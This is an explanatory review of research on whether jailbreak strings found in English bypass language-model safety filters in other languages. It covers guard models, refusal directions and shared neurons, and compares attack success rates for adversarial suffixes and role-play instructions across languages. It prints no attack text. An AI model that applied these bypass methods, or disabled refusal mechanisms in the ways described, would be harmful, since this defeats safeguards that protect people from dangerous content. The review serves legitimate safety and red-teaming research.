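# Cross-lingual transfer of safety-filter bypasses from English to other languages

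## What safety filters and adversarial strings are

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Companies build chatbots on these models and add safeguards, called safety filters, to keep the chatbots from helping anyone make a weapon or write malware. A safety filter may be a tendency to refuse that is trained into the model, or a separate program that screens the conversation. A bypass occurs when a harmful request gets past the filter and receives a harmful answer.

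Some bypasses depend on an adversarial string, a sequence of tokens found by computer search that makes a model or filter fail. These strings are often meaningless to people. Researchers have found most of the known strings using English, but people talk to chatbots in many languages. Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a string, behaviour or protection learned in one language also takes effect in another.

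### The path of a message

In many chatbot deployments, a user's question goes first to a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the operator can block the request before the main model processes it. Otherwise the main model answers or refuses, according to its own training. A second guard model may then screen the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report on a publicly downloadable guard model, states that most production deployments have guard models screening both requests and answers.

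The second check exists because harmless-looking requests can lead to harmful answers. A conversation may escalate slowly, or the model may pick up a hidden instruction from a retrieved web page. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. Chatbots display their answers as they write them, so a guard that waits for the full text comes too late unless the operator holds the answer back. HaloGuard 2.0 therefore updates the probability of harm at every token, and the operator can cut the answer off partway.

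Real systems arrange these checks in very different ways. The British government's chatbot has a simple version, which its developers describe in *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. One check tests whether the user's question is an attempt to break the system, and another compares the answer with a list of rules on matters such as personal information and illegal advice. Each check is an additional call to a language model, with the rules included in the prompt. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a more elaborate system, in which specially prompted or trained copies of Claude monitor conversations for particular kinds of violation. When one of them detects a problem, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely.

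Extra layers of filtering make bypasses less likely to succeed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first set of classifiers cut the success rate of attempted bypasses from 86% to 4.4%, but also made Claude refuse slightly more harmless questions (over-refusal). The newer system first runs a low-compute check on the model's internal activity. It sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and answer together.

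A string that gets past the model's own refusals may still fail against the product, because a guard model can catch the request or the answer. When a chatbot gives a harmful answer, an outside observer cannot easily tell which layer failed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, leaves open whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the classifiers around it, or both.

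### How refusal training and guard models learn

A language model learns languages from a very large body of general text, and later learns to refuse from a far smaller set of examples. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, point out that the refusal examples cover fewer languages than the general text. A model can therefore be fluent in a language in which it has seen hardly any refusals.

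Refusal training usually has two steps. Developers first show the model requests paired with ideal answers and adjust it to produce similar ones. Then the model writes its own answers, a scoring model grades them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally taught its models to either comply fully or refuse outright. This made their behavior brittle. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics but refused the same question when the wording sounded more malicious. From GPT-5 onwards, the company has instead scored each answer for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both between 0 and 1, and used the product r = h × s as the reward. An answer with a safety score of zero gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is, while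 a cautious general answer can score well. The number of refusals is therefore no longer a measure of how many answers are safe.

Another common method trains the model on pairs of answers. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) pair a refusal with a harmful answer for every harmful question and train the model to prefer the refusal. They had to build more than 4,000 pairs in each of 12 European languages themselves because so little of this data existed outside English.

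Guard models also learn from labelled examples, in their case to sort text. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a training set of 1.19 million samples. People labelled some of these, and several language models voted on the labels for others. The team included pairs of requests with nearly the same wording, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guard would not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. When the team doubled the share of safe examples, the guard began to pass borderline requests that it had earlier flagged.

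A guard can also learn accidental patterns from its training examples. Almost every harmful answer in the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0 was harmful from its opening token, so the guard learned to classify the request and largely ignore the answer. When Lenin and colleagues gave it pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. To correct this, they added a second round of training on 106,043 answers built around such mistakes. A guard could presumably also learn to rely on the language in which its harmful examples are written.

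That language is most often English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving language model safety and found that 113 of them, or 78.5%, contain only English. Ten contain only Chinese. This is indirect evidence about training, since 112 of the datasets are purely for evaluation and companies also hold private data. But *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) found a similar and growing imbalance across nearly 300 research publications. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and then only in a handful with plentiful data.

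Not all safety filters are trained mostly on English. Chinese makes up 26.6% of Qwen3Guard's training data and English 21.9%, and a second version of HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on about a million conversations in 17 languages. Still, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes multilingual safety data as inherently scarce, so the Qwen team machine-translated the data they had into 15 more languages. The field's filters can fairly be described as trained mostly on English, but this needs to be checked for any particular filter.

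### High- and low-resource languages

Researchers call a language high-resource when there is plenty of text in it for training, as with English, Spanish or Chinese, and low-resource when there is little, however many people speak it. Mustafa and Wu note that Bengali is commonly considered low-resource despite having roughly 230 million native speakers. They also distinguish a shortage of text from shortages of safety tests and of institutions able to build them. These shortages do not always occur together, and a language with only modest amounts of text may still have good tests.

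Studies differ in which languages they count as low-resource. Krasnodębska and colleagues, who compare European languages with one another, put Polish and Czech in the low-resource group, where another study might put Swahili. Averages for "low-resource languages" in two papers may therefore cover different sets of languages.

### Adversarial strings and their history

Many bypasses use ordinary, meaningful text, such as a role-play or a misleading pretext. The effect of an adversarial string depends instead on a particular sequence of tokens, which may or may not mean anything. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) traces the idea to 2019, when Wallace and colleagues showed that a computer could search for short sequences that push a language model towards a chosen output. They called these universal triggers because one sequence worked on many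 different inputs.

In 2023 Zou and colleagues adapted the approach to chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests. Their strings were suffixes added to such requests. The work attracted attention partly because the suffixes tend to be gibberish, which human testers are unlikely to come across. A suffix found on one model also appeared to work on others, including commercial models.

In this literature, a "universal" string works on many requests and a "transferable" one works on many models. Neither term implies anything about languages. Meade and colleagues tested such strings on 13 open models and found that even transfer between models was inconsistent. For example, strings found on one size of Meta's Llama 2 chatbot failed on the other size. The study did reproduce the earlier transfer to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, but found little transfer to GPT-4. All of these models are now several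 generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The usual measure is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Papers generally call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. A study may involve thousands of answers, so the grader is usually a judge model, a language model that decides whether another model's answers are safe. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that two such rates are comparable only if they accurately estimate comparable quantities. They liken an invalid comparison to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Similarly, a study that allows many attempts at each request and counts the best one will report a higher rate than a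 study that allows a single attempt, even on the same model.

With this yardstick it is possible to separate two claims that discussions of the subject often run together. One is that a string found in English keeps its effect when the conversation is in another language. The other is that the filter is weaker in that language anyway, with no string at all. Write U(L) for the unsafe-response rate in language L when the requests are plain, and U*(L) for the rate when the same requests carry the string. The two claims then concern different subtractions:

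- effect of the string in language L = U*(L) − U(L)
- existing weakness in language L = U(L) − U(English)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives harmful answers to 2% of plain English requests and 40% of those with an adversarial string, while in another language the figures are 25% and 30%. The string adds 38 percentage points in English but only 5 in the other language, where the other 25 points are present without it. Looking only at the 30% could therefore make the string seem to transfer better than it does. More safety training in the second language would address the 25 points, but making the model resist the string is a separate problem.

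Meade and colleagues report the first of these subtractions for their strings, although they set any negative result to zero, which hides cases where a string made a model safer. Studies of translated requests usually measure the second. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) took 200 harmful requests in English, produced versions in 60 languages, and tested several open models on both without any adversarial string. Olmo 3.1, from the Allen Institute for AI, gave harmful answers to none of the English originals and to 13.7% of the translated versions. Meta's Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, with 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. Because no string was used, such results don't show that bypasses transfer between languages, though they are sometimes read that way. The translated versions had also gone through some rewording, so the differences may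 not be due to language alone.

The published evidence supports four interpretations. A bypass found in English may carry over because a multilingual model uses partly shared mechanisms to handle harmful requests in different languages, and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) identifies such shared safety pathways. It may fail to carry over because the string depends on the exact tokens and model used in the search that found it, as the poor transfer between models suggests. The string may hardly matter, because filters that learned from English miss harmful requests in other languages even without it, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports from tests of its guard on translated requests. Finally, there may be no general rule, because the gap between languages varies from model to model and sometimes reverses. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo et al., 2026) found 22 of 61 model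 configurations more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

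## Why a bypass might carry across languages

The best argument for expecting transfer is that a model may use one internal mechanism to produce refusals in every language. If an adversarial string works by disturbing that mechanism, it should weaken refusals in Hindi or Korean as well as in English, even if whoever found it tested it only in English. Researchers have gathered a good deal of evidence for a shared mechanism, nearly all of it from small open models, because outsiders cannot inspect the workings of commercial chatbots. They know much less about how adversarial strings affect the mechanism.

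### Shared processing of meaning

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. Much of the computation in the middle layers seems to depend little on the language of the text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same internal features for smallness and oppositeness became active. These features activated one for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

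This sharing does not appear to depend on English dominating the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixtures of English and other languages, and found shared representations even when no language was dominant. A small set of features in the final layers determined the output language.

If refusal works the same way, a model recognises a harmful request in its middle layers, whatever the language, and produces the wording of its refusal in later layers. Sharing across languages also increases with model size, which suggests that large commercial models may share more than the small models in the studies below, though nobody outside the companies can check.

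### The refusal direction in 14 languages

In English at least, one pattern in the activations tracks whether a model is about to refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) established this, and the pattern is now known as the refusal direction. Researchers estimate it by comparing averages:

- refusal direction = average activations on harmful requests − average activations on harmless requests

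Each request then gets a score for how far its activations lie along that direction. A high score means the model is likely to refuse.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, repeated the measurement in English and 13 other languages, including German, Russian, Thai and Yoruba. They machine-translated the English requests and tested models on 572 harmful requests per language. The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

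Researchers altered the refusal signal inside the models, using a direction calculated only from English. Weakening the signal made the models answer many more harmful requests in the other languages too, and strengthening it mostly had the opposite effect. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well as the English one. The models therefore seem to have a common refusal mechanism that researchers can locate from any language in which the model refuses reliably, rather than an English mechanism that handles the other languages indirectly.

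Yet a shared refusal direction does not protect a model equally in every language. Before anyone altered these models, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 1.9% of the harmful requests in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Google's Gemma 2 9B answered 0.4% in English and 56.6% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by how clearly each model separates harmful from harmless requests. In English the two kinds form distinct clusters, while in other languages they lie closer together. The harmful requests that the models answered tended to fall in the region between the clusters. To put a number on this, the researchers used the silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

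| Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the highest silhouette score, as the explanation requires. But German has the lowest, and the model refuses almost as reliably in German as in English. Yoruba has the second-highest score, yet the model is by far the least safe in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to clusters that are compact but poorly separated. If they are right, the silhouette score alone cannot predict how a model will behave in a given language.

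The percentages also depend on the grader. Wang and colleagues translated the answers back into English and had a judge model called WildGuard classify them as refusals or compliance. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested the same version of Gemma on an extended version of the same request set, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The paper reports refusals for 66.6% of the harmful Yoruba requests, so about 33% were answered, compared with 57% in Wang and colleagues' test. A gap between English and Yoruba remains under either judge, but its size is uncertain. "Answered" also doesn't always mean "answered harmfully", since a confused or irrelevant reply can count as compliance.

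### One scale with different margins

A model can use the same mechanism in two languages and still have weaker protection in one of them. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the model gives each request a single refusal score and refuses whenever the score is above 3.

| | Average score, harmful requests | Average score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 1 |
| Another language | 3 | 2.5 |

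The scale is the same in both languages, and harmful requests score higher than harmless ones in both. But their average scores differ by 4 points in English and only half a point in the other language. If individual scores follow a bell curve around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, the model refuses about 98% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones in English. In the other language, it refuses 50% of harmful requests and 31% of harmless ones. Lowering the cutoff to 1 would raise refusals of harmful requests in that language to 98%, but the model would then refuse 93% of harmless ones too.

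Aziz and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals in that language had little to do with harm. Gemma 2 9B refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili but only 1.0% of harmless ones, which suggests that it still distinguished clearly between the two.

A milder failure is also possible in another language. If harmful requests averaged 3 and harmless ones −1, the margin would be as wide as in English, but all the scores would be lower relative to the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff would then fix this without causing over-refusal.

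Aziz and colleagues argue that low-resource languages are often closer to this second case. They tested three open models in 23 languages, grouped by their share of the text in Common Crawl, a large public web archive. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests even in the low-resource group, so they had not stopped following instructions.

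The researchers then scored the low-resource requests along a direction calculated only from high-resource languages. In most languages, a random harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring above a random harmless one. (In the invented example with averages of 3 and 2.5, that chance would be only 64%.) However, the scores of harmful requests had shifted down, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to find a better cutoff.

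The models thus seem to detect harm in some requests that they don't refuse. This supports the case for transfer, because even in languages where the models refuse less, they may represent harmfulness along the same direction as in English. However, the test may overstate how well the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless requests came from a general collection of everyday instructions, which probably differ from the harmful ones in topic and phrasing as well as in harmfulness. A direction that partly tracked those differences would also separate the two groups in translation.

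### The sharp change in Minionese

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) removes much of that difficulty with a newer benchmark that pairs every harmful request with a harmless one of the same sentence structure and length. The researchers translated 385 English pairs into 18 languages and grouped the languages into four tiers by the amount of training data available. They also included altered versions of the requests, such as ones that mix two languages. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere.

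Refusals did not decrease gradually from one tier to the next. The table shows the share of language and wording combinations for which each model mostly refused.

| Tier | Languages | Llama | Qwen | Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese | 75% | 88% | 75% |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili | 31% | 50% | 31% |

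The models were about as safe in the second tier of languages as in the first, but much less safe in the third. For a given combination, a model also tended either to refuse most requests or to answer most of them. A cutoff on a shared scale would produce this pattern. As the average score falls, little changes until it nears the cutoff, and then a small further fall turns most refusals into answers. However, each tier contains only four or five languages, and the models were much less safe in Swahili than in the other third-tier languages, so where the drop appears may partly depend on which languages were chosen.

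Ifebi and colleagues also applied a simple classifier to the models' activations. In the first three tiers, it could still tell harmful activations from harmless ones, even when the model went on to answer. They call this subthreshold activation, meaning that the signal of harm is present but too weak to set off a refusal. In the lowest tier, the classifier did little better than chance on Yoruba and Zulu in the late layers, so there was hardly any signal to act on. Aziz and colleagues had found usable signals in Yoruba, but they measured at a middle layer and without matched twins, and either difference could account for the disagreement.

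Refusal in English seems to involve several directions. Ifebi and colleagues fitted five, and only the first separated harmful from harmless requests well in other languages. The other four did almost nothing outside English or made the separation worse. A string that lowers activation along the first direction could plausibly affect many languages, whereas one that acts through the others would probably have little effect outside English.

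### Shared neurons and pathways

Directions describe the model's activity as a whole. Researchers also look for the particular parts of the model that produce refusals, and study whether the model uses the same parts in different languages.

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) searched two open models for neurons, the smallest units of the network, that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. They searched separately in English and in other languages, including Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali and Nepali. The neurons each other language shared with English made up less than 0.3% of the total. When the researchers disabled these shared neurons in Qwen3 8B, the average unsafe-response rate outside English rose from 18.1% to 27.6% on one set of requests. Disabling the same number of random neurons raised it only to 18.4%.

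*Who Bridges Safety?* extends the idea from single neurons to pathways, which are connections between safety-related neurons in successive layers. The researchers mapped the pathways for English and nine other languages and again disabled the shared ones. The average unsafe-response rates in the nine languages changed as follows:

| Model | Before | Random pathways disabled | Shared pathways disabled |
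|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% |

The random control is needed because damage to any part of a model might make it less safe. These results show that the damage has to be in particular places, which the model also uses for English. Languages that shared more pathways with English were safer to begin with and lost more safety when those pathways were disabled.

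Qwen became almost entirely unsafe, but Llama still refused nearly half of the requests, so it must have had other means of refusing. Oddly, disabling all of a language's safety pathways in Qwen, both shared and unshared, raised the unsafe-response rate to 82.7%, less than disabling the shared ones alone. Their effects evidently do not add up in a simple way, and the map of the pathways is probably incomplete.

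These experiments are stronger evidence for transfer than parallel directions are, because they show that changing parts of the model used in English caused failures in other languages, as the argument for transfer predicts, whereas two languages could have similar patterns of activity for unrelated reasons.

### Limits to the sharing

Wang and colleagues warned that their result might not extend to languages with very little training data, since Yoruba was the only clear example in their set. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated their tests on Qwen2.5 14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model answered 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, compared with 4.9% in English.

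Only the Belarusian refusal direction was nearly parallel to the English one. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English direction at the layer where Ivanova made the main comparison, but the two lined up better in later layers. The model may form a similar signal in both languages, but at different depths. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik had little reliable effect on refusals in any language, while the English direction affected refusals in all three other languages.

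That asymmetry matters here because most known strings come from English. For a bypass to transfer from English, the English mechanism only has to matter in the other language, even if that language has no equally good mechanism of its own. Ivanova tested only one model, though, and checked the machine translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so the Bashkir results are the least certain.

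*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) suggests that languages share the recognition of harm more than the production of a refusal. The paper studied Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised sub-networks. In the middle layers, the direction that marks harm was almost the same in English and in five Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. The change in activity that accompanied a refusal came later and ran in a nearly unrelated direction.

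Kompella and Mahajan found a similar pattern when they listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely associated with harmful requests. English shared five to seven of the ten with each Indian language in the middle of the network, but at most two by the last layer. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model that answered 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English.

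If this account is right, whether a string transfers should depend on what it disrupts. A string that keeps the middle layers from detecting harm might work in many languages, while one that interferes with the last steps of an English refusal might leave a Hindi refusal intact. Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before it answers, mostly in English script even when the user writes in an Indian language. Models that do this could rely on English processing even in conversations where the user writes no English.

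*Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined toxic text, a category related to harmful requests but broader. It found that some internal features associated with toxicity were common to several languages, especially in the middle layers, while others were not. The overlap was greatest between related languages, particularly European ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that requests in the low-resource languages it covers are only weakly connected to the internal patterns that represent harm in English, whether the requests are literal translations or adapted to the local culture. That evidence is correlational, so it carries less weight than the experiments in which researchers disabled parts of a model and observed the effect.

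The findings suggest that languages share a mechanism to different degrees. The overlap is large among languages with plenty of training data, and it shrinks or moves to other layers as data becomes scarce. Transfer is therefore most plausible between English and languages such as Spanish or German. In languages with the least data, refusal may already be so weak that a bypass string has little to overcome.

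### From a change inside the model to a typed string

All of this makes transfer possible but doesn't show that it happens. In the experiments on directions, neurons and pathways, researchers changed the model itself. A chatbot's user can only type tokens, which have to cause the right internal change by themselves, in whatever text surrounds them.

There is some evidence that a string can suppress a model's refusal signal in English. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports a test of one adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, a very small and now old model. Across 128 harmful requests, the suffix reduced the refusal signal to roughly the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. This links typed strings to the refusal mechanism that other languages appear to share. But the test covered only English, and one suffix on one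 model cannot show that strings generally work this way.

Triggers planted in training data can also work across languages, but in that case the model has learned to respond to the trigger. This transfer is not dependable either. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note reports of near-perfect transfer in larger models but found none in their own tests of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

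Even if a string acts on a shared scale, its success rates can be misleading. In the invented example above, harmful requests averaged 5 in English and 3 in the other language, and the model refused requests that scored above 3. Suppose a string lowers every English score by 3 points but every score in the other language by only 1. The average harmful request then scores 2 in both languages, and the model answers 84% of harmful requests in each. The string looks equally effective in both, although its effect inside the model was only a third as large in the other language as in English.

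Complete transfer inside the model can also look partial when measured by the share of harmful requests answered. If the string lowered scores by the full 3 points in both languages, that share would rise by 82 percentage points in English, from 2% to 84%. In the other language it would rise by only 50 points, because the model already answered half of the requests without the string. Ivanova found the same limit in Bashkir and Tajik, and allowed for it by dividing each increase by the largest increase still possible.

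## Why a bypass might not carry across languages

Even if a model uses the same refusal mechanism across languages, an English adversarial string may not disrupt that mechanism in another language. Adversarial strings often stop working after changes that seem smaller than a switch of language. Few tests address this directly, and the closest ones each leave out something essential.

### Failures between models

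In 2024, Meade and colleagues found that bypass strings transferred inconsistently between models when everything was in English. They produced new strings using groups of source models that had yielded successful strings in earlier work. On average, the new strings did not raise the unsafe-response rates of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B or one version of Starling 7B.

Those three models had all gone through preference training, which uses comparisons between answers. Such models often resisted even strings tailored to them. On Llama 2 13B, tailored strings raised the unsafe-response rate by an average of only 4 percentage points. Models that had only learned to imitate example answers were far easier to bypass, even though some looked safe at first, such as Saferpaca, which gave harmful answers to about 2% of plain requests. Meade and colleagues' search method did not reliably find strings that bypass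 preference-trained models universally, but they do not claim that such strings cannot exist.

Lightly retraining a model can be enough to stop a string from working on it. *Snare* (2026), a paper about defending models, took strings that worked on three families of models and tried them on lightly retrained versions of the same models. The success rate dropped to zero in all three families.

Transfer can also work well. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which strings found by automated search make a model answer in German. The table gives the share of answers in German for 20 prompts, first on the model used in the search and then on related models.

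| String found on | Same model | Similar-sized or smaller relative | Larger relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | 65% | 5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95% | 95% | not tested |

Developers don't train models to avoid responding in German, so these strings had less training to overcome than a bypass would. Even so, one of them failed almost completely on a larger model from the same family.

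These results follow some patterns. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 380 pairs of open models, using 33 kinds of bypass rather than machine-found strings alone. A bypass was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models represented ordinary text in similar ways. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that a string's success on new requests and models correlates much more strongly with how far it pushes internal activity away from the refusal direction than with how similar the requests are in meaning. On this evidence, the fact that a translated request means the same as the original is only a weak reason to expect the string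 to work on it.

### From another model to another language

A bypass string's failure to transfer between models is only indirect evidence about whether it transfers between languages. A user who switches from English to Korean is still talking to a model with the same weights and refusal training. The string's tokens also stay the same. The text around them changes, and usually so does the language of the answer.

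Meade and colleagues found that most strings tailored to the imitation-trained models also worked on new harmful requests, including requests from other subject areas. All of these requests were in English, however. A search that scores strings only on English conversations does not select for strings that also work in Korean, so if one did, that would be a by-product of the search.

Images provide a closer parallel. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, made tiny changes to pictures so that two open models would describe them wrongly. They tuned each change using one language, then asked for descriptions in others. The descriptions got worse in every language tested, and even changes tuned in Bengali affected descriptions in English and French. An input found by automated search can therefore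 work across languages within a single model.

But causing a wrong caption is different from bypassing a safety filter. Malik and colleagues also created images meant to draw out harmful text, and their conclusion lists jailbreaking among the tasks where they saw transfer. But they tuned and tested each of these images in the same language, so the experiment shows that the models were vulnerable in many languages, not that one image worked across them. Images also differ from typed strings because software can adjust a pixel by tiny amounts, while it can only swap a token for another token.

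Outsiders can't run the usual searches directly on a closed commercial chatbot, so a string found on an open model in English would have to work on a different model as well as in a different language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of strings still work after the change of model and 50% after the change of language. If the two outcomes are independent, only 15% work after both changes. They may not be independent, since a string with a strong effect on refusal might be more likely to work after either change.

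### The Aalborg experiment

The most extensive test of machine-found strings outside English among these studies is a master's thesis from Aalborg University. Jacobsen (2025), in *Security Alignment of Large Language Models via Jailbreaking Attacks*, machine-translated a set of harmful requests from English into 12 other languages and ran a new search for strings in each. He tested two older models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and sorted the outcomes by hand into successful, failed and ambiguous. These are some of the results for Vicuna, with about 50 cases per language:

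| Language | Successful | Failed | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| Russian | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| Swedish | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| Bosnian | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| Hindi | 26% | 4% | 70% |
| Icelandic | 2% | 0% | 98% |
| Bengali | 0% | 6% | 94% |
| Sinhala | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Llama 2 was harder to bypass. The strings succeeded in 24% of English cases and at most 8% of cases in any other language. The model nearly always replied in English, whatever the language of the request.

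Jacobsen had expected the opposite pattern, because earlier studies of plain translated requests had found more harmful answers in low-resource languages. The ambiguous answers help explain the difference. Some broke off before it was clear whether they would be harmful. In the Indian languages, Vicuna often began a sentence and then repeated its last few words over and over. Such an answer is useless to someone seeking harmful information, but it isn't a refusal.

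On these two models, an English string would probably have produced few harmful answers in Icelandic or Bengali, since even strings made for those languages rarely did. The models' poor command of the languages, rather than the strings, seems to have been the obstacle. Current models are much more fluent, so the low success rates may not apply to them. Jacobsen also had to use smaller search settings for some languages because of memory problems, which makes the comparison with English less exact.

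The thesis does not test cross-lingual transfer, because each language had its own strings. Jacobsen suggests testing it in future work by reusing the strings found in English on the translated requests.

### An English instruction with requests in other languages

An earlier study, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), did keep the English part of the prompt unchanged. Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages, creating the MultiJail dataset. They gave the requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 with and without an English role-play instruction that was circulating online. The table shows the unsafe-response rates, with the effect of the instruction in the last column.

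| Model | Language of request | Without instruction | With instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | English | 0.63% | 72.06% | 71.43 points |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Nine others (average) | 10.19% | 80.92% | 70.73 points |
| GPT-4 | English | 0.95% | 28.25% | 27.30 points |
| GPT-4 | Nine others (average) | 5.96% | 40.71% | 34.75 points |

Deng and colleagues conclude that other languages make the instruction more dangerous, but the figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo don't support this. The instruction raised that model's unsafe-response rate by almost the same amount in English and in other languages. The rate was about 9 points higher outside English with the instruction, and nearly 10 points higher without it. For GPT-4, the instruction added about 7 points more outside English than in English.

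The English instruction kept its effect when the request was in another language. This is good evidence of transfer, but only for text the model can understand. A model that understands English can apply an English instruction to a question in Thai. When Deng and colleagues translated the instruction as well, GPT-3.5-Turbo's average rate outside English fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suggest that the model understood the translated instruction less well.

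A meaningless string can't work this way, since there is nothing in it to understand. The MultiJail result therefore provides little evidence about whether machine-found strings would transfer.

*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) also reports strong transfer of readable English instructions, with success rates above 58% in each of 12 South Asian languages. However, the tasks inside the instructions were harmless ones based on Wikipedia text, and compliance counted as a successful attack. The rate was close to 100% in the free-form part of the test, but a chatbot should answer harmless questions. These figures therefore cannot be compared with unsafe-response rates.

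### A mixed prompt in ten languages

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) is a later study that comes closest to a direct test. Atil and colleagues took a prompt that earlier researchers had tuned for GPT-4o, which combines readable rules with an adversarial string, and tried it on six models in ten languages. GPT-4o judged the responses. The table shows unsafe-response rates for 200 harmful requests, without and then with the prompt.

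| Model | English | Spanish | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% → 15% | 4% → 7.5% | 6% → 5% | 8% → 82% | 5.5% → 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% → 0% | 4% → 14.5% | 5% → 44% | 1.5% → 13% | 6% → 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2% → 99.5% | 5% → 98.5% | 12.5% → 94.5% | 15.5% → 88% | 39.5% → 83% |
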